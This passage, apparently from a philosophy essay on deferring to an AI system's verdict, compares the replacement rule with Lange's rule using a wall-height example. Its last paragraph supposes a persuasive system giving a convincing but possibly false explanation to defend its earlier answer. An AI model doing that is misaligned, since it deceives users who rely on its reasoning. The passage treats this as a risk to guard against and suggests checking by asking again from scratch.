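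Taken literally, the replacement rule would keep her at 95% in both cases, because the verdict has replaced all her reasons about the wall. Its defenders can reasonably reply that the verdict replaces only those reasons, so she may still use evidence that the source is unreliable. But the height of the wall is both a reason about the wall and evidence that the source is unreliable. If she may use it, the replacement rule is hard to tell apart from Lange's.

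Lange's rule handles the case better. She should reconsider in light of the true height, because the system did not take it into account. She should keep deferring despite the puzzling division, because a single apparent error is weak evidence that the system keeps making them. If she weighs all her evidence, she should also become very slightly less confident, but the difference is too small to matter.

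Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking it to update its answer. But if she objects that the wall is six metres high, a persuasive system may give her a convincing explanation of why that makes no difference, whether or not it does. She would learn more by starting again with the correct height, without mentioning the first answer, and seeing whether the new answer is different. If it is the same, either the height does not matter or the system is failing to take it into account. An engineer could tell her which, probably without reading all forty pages.
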